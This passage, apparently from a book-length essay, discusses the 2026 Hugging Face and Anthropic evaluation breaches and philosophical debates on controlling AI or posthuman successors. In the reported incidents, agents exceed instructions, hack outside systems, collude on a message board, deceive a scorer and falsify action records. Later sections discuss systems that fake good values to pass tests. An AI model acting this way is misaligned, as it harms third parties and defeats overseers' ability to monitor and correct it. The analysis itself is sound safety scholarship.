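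The trouble began with exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden text without solving the exercise. But they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so they could have got full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

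Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but justified it by the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's machines until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the message board joined the attack.

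Brin hoped that powerful minds would hold one another to account. Here a few agents objected, but most encouraged one another. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model with a common interest in deceiving the scorer, so this isn't quite the arrangement Brin had in mind. But it suggests that having AI systems supervise one another gives little protection if they are all alike.

### How people stopped the agents

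OpenAI's timeline starts on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the exercises. The agents were communicating again by 8 July.

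Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. The next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Over the following week, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the exercises, and a day later OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face.

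OpenAI then quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up its neural network. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI still had control by correction, since it could end the runs and lock the model away. But 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert, the kind of delay that worried Wiener.

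OpenAI says that better monitoring would have shortened the delay. It has software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but the software wasn't running on these exercises. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that models in the exercises were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and it had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this behaviour, so the monitor might do worse against behaviour nobody had seen before.

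The investigators also had trouble with oversight. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most very long, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. These assistants made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the assistants lied but couldn't rule it out. Like Aguirre's slow chief executive, the investigators depended on fast subordinates whose work they couldn't fully check.

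At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were usually trying to deceive the scorer. But a record falsified for that purpose can mislead a human overseer just as easily as one meant to deceive people.

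The investigation also left important questions open. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events up to 13 July, before its own cluster was compromised. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

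### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open.

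Three models were responsible. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

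An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise, it ended the attack without being told to.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity exercises on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the three organisations four days later. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training.

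The newest of the three models behaved best, and Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this. But each model faced a different situation, and Anthropic warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison. The research model also broke into a real system before it stopped.

### Faulty set-ups and faulty dispositions

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had instructions to attack and had good reason to think their targets were imaginary. OpenAI accepts that its incident involved both missing safeguards and misaligned behaviour.

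One way to separate the two is to ask what a better-disposed system would have done in the same position. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to join in. Anthropic's research model stopped once it understood where it was, while Opus 4.7 carried on after reaching a similar understanding, and the open connection can't explain that difference. Mythos 5 is a harder case because it seems to have sincerely reached the wrong conclusion, though Anthropic thinks it went further than was ideal whatever it believed.

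Engineers know how to fix most of the faults in the set-ups. They can close a connection, remove impossible tasks and switch on the monitors. Yet OpenAI had tested and validated its sealed environment, and the agents still got out through flaws nobody had known about. Makers have to rely more on a system's disposition as it becomes more capable.

The evidence about disposition is less comforting. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat and to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded these attempts. The engineers wanted a model that solved difficult problems, but the model they produced wouldn't give up even when a problem was impossible. Control by shaping failed here even though the makers could measure the system's behaviour throughout training. OpenAI is now building training exercises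 that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

METR says it has recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's report on the breach also cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which described unsanctioned behaviour in its own security tests, and notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases and find out how training and deployment produced the motives behind them.

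### Recoverable harm and lasting loss

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Citing the International AI Safety Report, backed by 29 governments, they say that evidence of the relevant capabilities is growing but that current systems still can't cause such a loss. The document came out in July after a meeting in May, so it predates the investigations published in August.

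Earlier in the year, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and reached a compatible conclusion. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR judged that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. The July breach was more than a small operation, but people regained control once they acted.

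By this standard, the incidents caused recoverable harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step towards a permanent catastrophe doesn't automatically support later steps. The breach is strong evidence that agents can escape a sealed environment, work together and spread through another company's computers. But people stopped these agents, so the breach is no evidence that people would be unable to do so.

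Several weaknesses in the agents helped people in July, but a superintelligence might have none of them. The agents ran largely on computers that OpenAI controlled, wrote out their plans in language that people and monitoring software could read, and often got in one another's way. A superintelligence might also be better at recognising when it had gone outside its instructions, but most of OpenAI's agents recognised this and still joined the attack.

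The incidents are also weaker evidence about the limits of control than they might seem. Bengio and colleagues say that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and OpenAI had a monitor that it hadn't applied. A more careful company might have avoided the breach. But two leading laboratories left working safeguards off during some of their riskiest tests, which supports Aguirre's separate argument that the conditions in which companies develop AI undermine control.

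Both companies stopped work when they discovered the problem, which is evidence that developers can still halt their systems in practice. But these were evaluations and training runs, which a company can suspend at some loss. Neither company had to switch off a system that essential services depended on.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed but added that it might be the last one people get. If later systems cause fewer visible incidents, their makers may have trained them better or supervised them more closely, or the systems may have become better at hiding what they do. The makers couldn't tell which from the falling number of incidents alone.

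## Could posthumans be controlled, or judged before they exist?

OpenAI could stop most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. The philosopher David Roden writes about beings that nobody could control in this way, because they would no longer need anything people supply. He argues that nobody can judge such beings until some exist, and concludes that people have an interest in making them. The historian Michael Bess starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that people should wait.

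### Leaving the human network

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) defends speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. The claim is only about what is possible, whereas transhumanists say that altering people would be good. Roden writes "alteration" instead of "enhancement" because posthumans might not be better versions of humans. For example, people who shared thoughts directly in a rich format without words might stop needing language. They might then lose a central human capacity, the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, and gain one that humans have no concept for.

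Roden counts machines among the possible descendants because he thinks humans have never been purely biological. Dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults, and people need a system devised by others to multiply large numbers. He calls the whole network of people, domestic animals, tools, languages and institutions the "Wide Human". Anything that depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it, such as a toothbrush, is part of it. According to his disconnection thesis, a part becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to leave the network and function on its own, and its descendants are posthuman too. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls posthumans "feral technological entities" and specifies that they must be agents, since otherwise discarded phones would count as posthuman.

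On this definition, whether a being is posthuman depends on its independence, not its intelligence. Present AI systems don't qualify, because people build them, maintain them and supply their electricity. A superintelligence that relied on human power stations wouldn't qualify either, but a much less intelligent machine might if it could mine raw materials, repair itself and copy itself.

Disconnection is also different from loss of control. Feral pigs no longer depend on farmers, but farmers can still shoot them. When something disconnects, people can no longer correct it by withholding what it needs. They lose all ability to correct it only if it can also defeat their other means, as a successor probably could. In his 2018 paper, Roden expects posthumans to acquire purposes that humans did not set, so their makers couldn't rely on commanding or shaping them either.

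### Why Roden doesn't describe them

If humans had an essence, a set of properties that every human must have, people could judge posthumans in advance by considering which of those properties they would lack. For example, if the capacity for moral deliberation were essential, one way to become posthuman would be to lose it, and people could say beforehand that this would be a change for the worse. Roden compares this method to theology that describes God only by saying what God is not. He rejects it because essences seem to play no part in the best scientific explanations of how living things and societies arose. He thinks posthumans would differ from humans as a new species differs from the population it split from, and that people could infer nothing from the split itself about what the new beings are like.

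He also doubts that anyone could predict them. Many unrelated technologies might lead to disconnection, and the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working prototype. He therefore thinks it plausible that disconnection is "diachronically emergent", meaning that it results from a process over time and nobody can work out the result without letting the process run. Once people have seen it happen, they can predict that the same causes will produce it again.

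*Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) described an impasse. Transhumanists can't responsibly ignore posthumans their projects might create, but they may have no way to evaluate them, since ideas such as autonomy might not apply to a being with no sense of itself as a continuing subject. By 2013 Roden thought there was a way out. He found no reason to believe that humans would be unable in principle to understand posthumans, and suggested that beings able to think in both human and posthuman ways might act as interpreters. They could do this only after posthumans existed.

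### From an interest in knowing to an interest in making

Roden's ethical argument has three steps.

1. People's technical activity may produce posthumans, so people have an interest in evaluating the posthuman condition.
2. They can evaluate it only by witnessing the emergence of posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.
3. So they have an interest in making or becoming posthumans.

In 2013 Roden limited the conclusion to cases where making or becoming posthumans would probably help people understand them. His 2011 abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, went further. He argued there that becoming posthuman is better than watching, because those who change may be able to shape posthuman life, and that anything less amounts to rejecting the value of that life without knowing what its value is.

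The interest in step 1 may depend on a choice that people haven't yet made. A walker who finds an unfamiliar berry wants to know whether it is poisonous because she might eat it. She could find out by eating it, but she could also leave it alone and stop caring. Roden can reply that people can't avoid posthumans so easily, since ordinary research may lead to them without anyone intending it. He points out that Boole and Frege's nineteenth-century work on formal languages later shaped computer programming, which no one at the time could have foreseen. This is a good reason to keep watching research for signs of disconnection, but a much weaker reason to cause a disconnection.

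Step 2 is too strong if people need to know only enough to make a decision. They may have grounds to fear that a posthuman would take over the farmland even if they have no idea what it is like to be one. Roden himself says that disconnection might happen gradually, so people could learn a good deal from partly disconnected beings that they could still restrain.

Irreversibility matters at step 3. Information is useful to a decision-maker when it can change what they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posthumans are equally likely to turn out well, worth 100, or badly, worth −100. If the makers could undo a bad result early, the failed trial might be worth only −10.

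| Choice | If posthumans turn out well | If they turn out badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make them, with the power to undo it | 100 | −10 | 45 |
| Make them, with no power to undo it | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Don't make them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The makers learn the same thing in the first two rows, but in the second they learn it too late to use it, so making posthumans is no better than not making them. If the bad outcome were human extinction and counted as −1,000, the average in the second row would fall to −450. Makers would gain from Roden's experiment mainly if they kept control by correction, and they are least likely to be able to correct a disconnected being more powerful than they are. His argument works better for weak posthumans that people could still contain, and the lessons might then help with stronger ones.

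Roden considers the objection that precaution should come first. Versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on those who want to do something that might cause great harm. He replies that a version strict enough to forbid any uncertain long-term effect would forbid nearly every technology, and even forbid giving one up. A reasonable version requires some evidence of possible harm before anyone applies it. If disconnection is emergent, that evidence won't be available until a technology is about to produce a disconnection, so people have to put themselves in a position to see the evidence. In the earlier abstract, he says precaution requires knowing the worst case, which people can't know.

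Roden is right about the strict version. But his reply to the reasonable version supports developing a technology up to the point where the danger becomes visible and then examining it, not going past that point. The worst case also isn't entirely unknown, since he mentions the rapid extinction of all humans as a possibility. We can recognise that outcome as bad for humans without knowing what posthumans would experience.

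By 2018 Roden himself had described a difficulty very like the walker's. He wrote that people can't deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the deliberation, because they can evaluate posthuman prospects only by bringing them about. He also concluded that, if the concept of an agent is as open as he had come to think, the disconnection thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened. That makes the experiment harder to carry out, since witnesses might not recognize a disconnection.

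### Bess's case for waiting

In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, Bess imagines an android built to think and want things as people do. The android looks for ways to improve itself, finds several dozen, and makes the changes. These make it cleverer, so it finds more. The third round takes about half as long as the first, and within weeks its designers no longer recognise it.

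Bess calls the underlying problem the paradox of autonomous intelligent agency. People would design such beings, but the beings could break completely free of human control and turn themselves into something nobody designed. They might cherish people, ignore them as people ignore the microbes in their gut, or mine human bodies for trace elements. Like Roden, Bess holds that people can't know which until they have created these beings and dealt with them, and he adds that by then it will be "much too late" if things go badly.

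Bess doesn't think safeguards would help. Makers could keep an entity without real autonomy under fairly firm control, but he expects it would be of limited use. He thinks one with real autonomy would get around its off switch and revise the moral code its makers had built in. He concludes that people should defer creating such beings until they are "completely certain that they would not prove harmful".

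The dilemma depends on treating autonomy as all or nothing, and on assuming that an autonomous being would want to escape its own values. A loving mother is autonomous and clever, but she doesn't look for a way to stop loving her children. Bess would need a further reason to think the android would experience a built-in value as a restraint. His scenario of repeated redesign gives him a better argument, because a being that rebuilds itself many times might lose a value by accident.

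His test for ending the deferral is also impossible to pass. If people can learn what these beings are like only by creating them, they can never be certain beforehand that the beings are harmless, so a deferral that lasts until people are certain is a permanent ban. Roden's objection to the strict precautionary principle applies here. A more workable test would require good evidence that the risk is low, which people might gather from weaker or partly dependent systems.

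Even with a softer test, Bess draws the better conclusion from the premise that he and Roden share. Waiting keeps both options open, because people can't undo the creation of a being they can't control. Waiting does have drawbacks, such as illnesses that a successor might have cured, and it is a mistake if those drawbacks are large enough. But a claim that they are that large has to rest on what people already have reason to expect of posthumans, not on ignorance of what posthumans are like.

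### When the maker becomes the successor

Enhancement seems to offer a way around the control problem, because makers who become the successors themselves don't have to control anyone else. Both den Otter and de Garis's Cyborgs hoped to do this.

Suppose a woman gets a new brain implant every year. Premise 2 of the argument from uncontrollability, that makers without control can't justifiably expect a successor to serve their ends, is much weaker in her case than in a laboratory's. Her successor begins with her memories and values, and she can see how each implant has changed her before she gets the next. She can also correct a change, to some extent, by having an implant removed.

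But she has to want the implant removed. If the fourth one makes her much cleverer and also weakens her attachment to her children, she will no longer mind that change when she decides whether to reverse it. Bostrom argues that a being won't want to change its fundamental values. This gives her a reason to refuse an implant that she knows will have this effect, but it doesn't protect her from one whose effects she fails to foresee.

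Roden presents an extreme case of this difficulty, an imaginary "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any detail of its own structure without losing the ability to make further alterations. He assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can infer the mental from the physical. Such an agent could plan a change to its body in perfect detail and have no idea what it would believe or want afterwards. The ordinary vocabulary of beliefs and desires would be useless to it. Roden calls this an ideal limit and allows that nothing in the real world may come close. The agent might also learn from experience which changes affect which desires, as doctors learned that certain drugs relieve depression well before they understood why. But that experience would be of little help with new kinds of change, and radical self-alteration would consist largely of these.

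For everyone else, the control problem is the same as before. The woman's neighbours did not design her implants, can't command her, and can judge her new values only from what they knew of her old ones. They may even have less control over her than a laboratory has over an AI model. Engineers can retrain or delete a model, but few people think it acceptable to do either to a person who has committed no crime. The law can still restrain her as long as the police are strong enough to enforce it.

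### The unenhanced and the designed child

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed an international treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require governments to ban starting a pregnancy by cloning, or with an embryo deliberately given genetic changes that its descendants would inherit. They argued that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children and that, if these succeeded, a new species or subspecies would emerge. They thought its members would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", or that ordinary humans might strike first, much as de Garis's Terrans would. They called this potential for genocide predictable, and described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

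Much of their case is about who should decide. They say that no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet should make that choice. They want a ban because people who wish to go ahead would then bear the burden of proof and have to get the law changed first. Europe already has a binding treaty that covers more than individual patients, the Oviedo Convention of 1997. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* describes it as notable for its focus on the species itself.

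The forecast of genocide is weaker than the argument about consent. Annas, in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, bases it on a thousand years, beginning with the Crusades, in which people labelled their enemies subhuman and killed them. That record is good evidence about humans, and so about genetically altered people who still think much as humans do, but it is weaker evidence about beings as strange as Roden's posthumans. Altered people also might not form a separate group. Many would have unaltered parents, cousins and friends, at least in the early generations, and it might be hard to draw a line between the two groups.

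Most critics of genetic enhancement have other concerns. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, notes that many write about fairness and the relationship between parents and children, while Annas and colleagues are among those who fear for the species. The best-known objection about parents comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who worried in *The Future of Human Nature* that parents who choose a child's genes control the child too much. A child can argue with her upbringing and reject it when she grows up, but she can't do the same with genes her parents chose before she was born. She may find it hard to think of herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her.

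Annas and colleagues quote a related objection to cloning from Hans Jonas. A clone would grow up knowing too much about himself, because he would have seen how the same genes turned out in someone else, and other people would know too much about him too. Jonas thought this would deprive him of a freedom that depends on ignorance.

Choosing a child's genes may give parents less control than these objections suggest. Annas and colleagues themselves stress that a gene rarely has a single function and that genes interact unpredictably, so a child designed to be musical might not be. Jonas's objection would still hold, because a clone could suffer from other people's expectations even if those expectations were wrong.

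Habermas's worry and the fear for the unenhanced can both be justified. Parents could have too much control by shaping, which they exercise once and can't take back, while their neighbours may have too little control by correction if the child grows up to be far more capable than they are. Habermas's distinction between upbringing and design also bears on Bostrom's defence of shaping a superintelligence, in which he compared it to parents passing on their values. If a successor could never question the values it was given, giving it those values would be closer to choosing a child's genes than to raising her.

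### Walker's bet on better people

The philosopher Mark Walker argued in his 2009 essay *Ship of Fools* that people should create posthumans for safety's sake. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he grants that this may be a very dangerous social experiment but says "it is even more dangerous not to attempt it". He thinks technological advances make it highly probable that a future with only humans will end in extinction.

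*Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009) reconstructs the comparison of three policies that leads Walker to this conclusion. The first is to relinquish dangerous technologies such as genetic engineering. To be completely safe, every country would have to destroy its tools and somehow its knowledge too, and Walker expects this to fail as alcohol prohibition did in the United States. The second, "steady-as-she-goes", is to keep developing the technologies but not use them on people. This would not stop amateurs from using the same tools to make a plague. The third is to create posthumans, who would be cleverer and more virtuous and so better able to lead civilisation through the danger.

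Verdoux accepts the conclusion even though he is a pessimist about technology. He cites John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction within 500 years, Bostrom's of at least a 25% chance of self-annihilation within 100 years, and Martin Rees's of a 50% chance that intelligent life won't survive this century. But these are all guesses at the total risk, and comparing the three policies requires an estimate of how much that risk would rise or fall if posthumans existed.

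Walker's case depends heavily on what posthumans would want. A critic at The New Atlantis calls his argument close to a tautology: if the project produces wiser and more virtuous beings, they will do wiser and more virtuous things. The critic asks why posthuman virtue should look like virtue to humans, and compares humans to a cat who doesn't see that her owner is doing her a favour by feeding her less. Posthumans might also replace human civilisation instead of leading it. Walker would then have to count their survival as ours to say that extinction had been avoided.

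Even if their motives turn out worse than he hopes, he says, posthumans probably wouldn't have "much more capacity for evil than we have", because humans can already destroy civilisation, or soon will be able to. However, that comparison leaves out how each would fare afterwards. A human who releases a plague risks his own life and destroys the hospitals, farms and power stations he depends on. A being that had disconnected in Roden's sense would depend on none of them, so it would have one less reason to hold back.

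Good motives wouldn't be enough either. One reader of the New Atlantis post objected that Walker doesn't explain how posthumans would protect against a malicious biohacker, and that the wisest people don't run the world today. Even in a world with a thousand brilliant and virtuous posthumans, one angry human could still have a gene-editing kit. The posthumans would have to detect him, stop him or develop a vaccine in time, and any made from altered embryos would first need a couple of decades to grow up.

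Verdoux's own suggestions are more modest and include drugs and implants that help people think about complicated dangers. A public health team with better memories and longer attention spans might well catch a biohacker sooner. Its members would still depend on salaries, electricity and other people, and their governments could dismiss them.

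## If makers could not control it, could they still have reason to build it?

Zenarchy thought a successor would have "no sane value" for its builders if nobody could command it, or stop or change it once it was running. His conclusion relies on premise 2, that makers without control can't justifiably expect a successor to serve their ends. But people often rely on things they can't control, including the weather and their grown-up children, and doing so is often rational.

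### Chances and stakes

The usual way to assess a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its chance and add the results, which gives the expected value. Let *p* be the chance that a successor turns out well, *B* the benefit if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't, both measured against not building it.

Expected value of building = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Building is better than not building when *p* is greater than *L* / (*B* + *L*). This means *p* has to be above 50% if the benefit and the loss are equally large, and above about 91% if the loss is ten times the benefit.

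This formula has no term for control. Suppose two laboratories each build a system to end malaria, and nobody can recall either system after its release. The first laboratory has good evidence that its system cares about patients, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 95%. The second rewarded its system for the number of injections it gave, and puts the chance at 5%. If a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one −100, the expected value of building is 90 for the first laboratory and −90 for the second. Neither has control by correction, so the lack of it can't by itself determine whether they have reason to build.

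If makers can't correct a failing system, they can't halt it early to limit their losses, so *L* is larger. Being unable to correct it may also reduce *B*. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that powerful AI systems might do: dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them by taking away the means to build a good life, or disenfranchise humanity by ending its influence over where civilisation goes. Some philosophers think a master dominates a servant even if he never gives an order. If they are right, people could be healthy and rich under a kind superintelligence and still have lost something important. But power over others can be legitimate, as in Bales's example of a basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their good.

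The conclusion that nobody has a rational case for building depends on the further premise that *p*, the probability that an uncontrolled successor turns out well, is low. Even if makers without control couldn't know *p*, that wouldn't show it is low, because a maker who has no idea has no more reason to choose 1% than 99%. To think *p* is low, she needs some reason to expect an uncontrolled successor to turn out badly by default.

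### The case for a bad default

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, intelligence alone won't make a successor kind. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. Some may be very unlikely, as a human genius who devotes her life to counting blades of grass would be.

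The complexity of human values is a reason to think that it is hard to give a system good goals. Yudkowsky imagined designers who remembered everything people care about except avoiding boredom, and who might get a future in which people live through one perfect moment again and again. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. In both cases the designers leave out something that hardly anyone would think to mention.

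Training can also go wrong in simpler ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because engineers had rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The engineers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its reward was fine, but it had learned to pursue something that usually went along with the reward.

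Small errors in successors' values could matter a great deal if the successors compete with people for resources. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could both be happy with red cubes, but they may still fight over the energy needed to make them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold an extreme version of the view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they regard disaster as almost certain and want a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. But he adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help people through the transition. They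 apparently think that sufficiently capable makers could avoid disaster.

### How close is close enough?

Some of Grace's many counterarguments are reasons to doubt that AI systems could overpower people. These don't help once we grant that nobody could control the successor, but her points about values still apply.

People disagree about values, and might still disagree however long they thought, but few would call a future shaped by somebody else's values worthless. Grace infers that a range of values is acceptable, and a system's values only have to fall within it. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems that generate faces almost never do, because they have learned from many examples. She thinks leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory.

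This is a good reply to the boredom example, but generating a face is an easier task. A face generator only has to produce a typical face, while a powerful system acting on its values would look for the outcome that scores highest, which may be unlike anything in its training. People can also check a face by looking at it. Grace concedes that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

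She also points out that taking over the world is worthwhile only for goals that reach far into the future. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game won't spend that time acquiring property. A successor with only short-term goals would therefore be less worrying, but many of the reasons for wanting a successor involve long projects.

Grace then repeats the argument for disaster with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, they seek power, and they can do things no individual can. People regard the results as a problem but not a threat to human survival. This shows that imperfect goals and great ability are not enough by themselves to cause catastrophe. However, corporations consist of people, and governments can fine them or break them up, while an uncontrollable successor would lack these restraints. Grace concludes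 that the risk is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

Thorstad argues that a successor could have misaligned values without causing a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but quite harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or care so much about something else that it would disempower humanity anyway. He thinks no known training failure comes close to this.

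He also tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. He asked what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Even that model could supply the obvious exceptions, so designers don't have to spell out every one. But a model can understand a limit and still ignore it. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that they were exceeding their instructions and carried on.

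The argument that a successor would be bad by default is strongest against people who expect intelligence alone to make it good. It is weaker against makers who train a successor on a vast record of human life, because they have at least some reason to expect human-like values. Nobody has shown how strong that reason is, so it is hard to defend a confident claim that *p* is very high or very low.

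### Children, surgeons and courts

If people never had reason to create or rely on something they couldn't control, it would be irrational to have children, undergo surgery or found a court. Parents can't command or correct a grown-up child, a patient under anaesthetic can't stop the surgeon, and a court may rule against its founders. Anyone who accepts that these choices can be rational has to explain why building a superintelligence they couldn't control would be different.

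A patient trusts a surgeon largely because surgeons have done the operation many times and she can find out how many patients survived. The operation may be irreversible, but the surgeon has power over her for only a few hours and has to answer to the hospital afterwards.

Parents can rely on the record of billions of earlier children, most of whom grew up to care about other people. A child who turns out badly will have roughly as much power as any one of his neighbours, and together they can restrain him. The founders of a court give up the power to dictate its decisions, but the judges are human and depend on other officials to enforce their rulings. Later generations can also correct the court by appointing new judges or amending the constitution.

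| | Track record | Power | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown-up child | Billions of earlier children | About equal to other people's | Not the birth, but others can restrain the adult |
| Surgeon | Known results of similar operations | Very great, for a few hours | Often not |
| Court | Centuries of earlier courts | Great, but officials have to enforce its rulings | Usually, with new judges or an amendment |
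| Uncontrollable superintelligence | None at its level of ability | Far greater than people's, with no time limit | No |

It can be reasonable to trust a surgeon even when nobody can undo a mistake. But a patient would be foolish to trust a surgeon who had never operated, answered to nobody and would have power over her forever. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be in much the same position. It would be more powerful than people, and people couldn't reverse the decision to build it, so its makers would have to rely almost entirely on evidence about how it would behave.

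Weaker AI systems provide some of that evidence. But a system with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and loses that reason when they can't. Children sometimes behave well for the same reason, but parents have seen how other people's children turned out after leaving home.

Grace argues that uncertainty about AI systems' values makes them less attractive to employers, even if the systems are aligned. An employer who can't tell whether a system shares her aims has to allow for the chance that it doesn't. The makers of a successor have to allow for the same chance, with far more at stake.

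### Shaping that nobody can check

Control by shaping could still give makers a reason to build. If they gave a successor good values before it started, *p* would be high even though they could not intervene afterwards.

The usual objection is that makers couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. Thorstad mentions that advanced systems are often too complex to interpret, and that a system that wanted to disempower people would have an incentive to hide it. These problems limit what makers can justifiably believe about the system's values, but they don't make those values any worse.

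Suppose half the systems a training method produces have good values, and those systems always pass a test of their behaviour. How much the makers learn from a pass depends on how often the bad systems pass too.

| Share of bad systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is good |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

If every clever impostor passes a test, makers cannot tell from a pass whether a system is genuine. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't help if the impostors recognised it each time. Makers would need evidence that is harder to fake, perhaps from reading the network's internal workings, but Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret despite recent advances.

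The objection is therefore strong against anyone who would rely on behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible or make *p* low. In the bottom row of the table, the makers still believe that half the systems are good, as they did before the test. Whether that starting figure is justified depends on the dispute about defaults.

### Agar on problems that people can expect to solve

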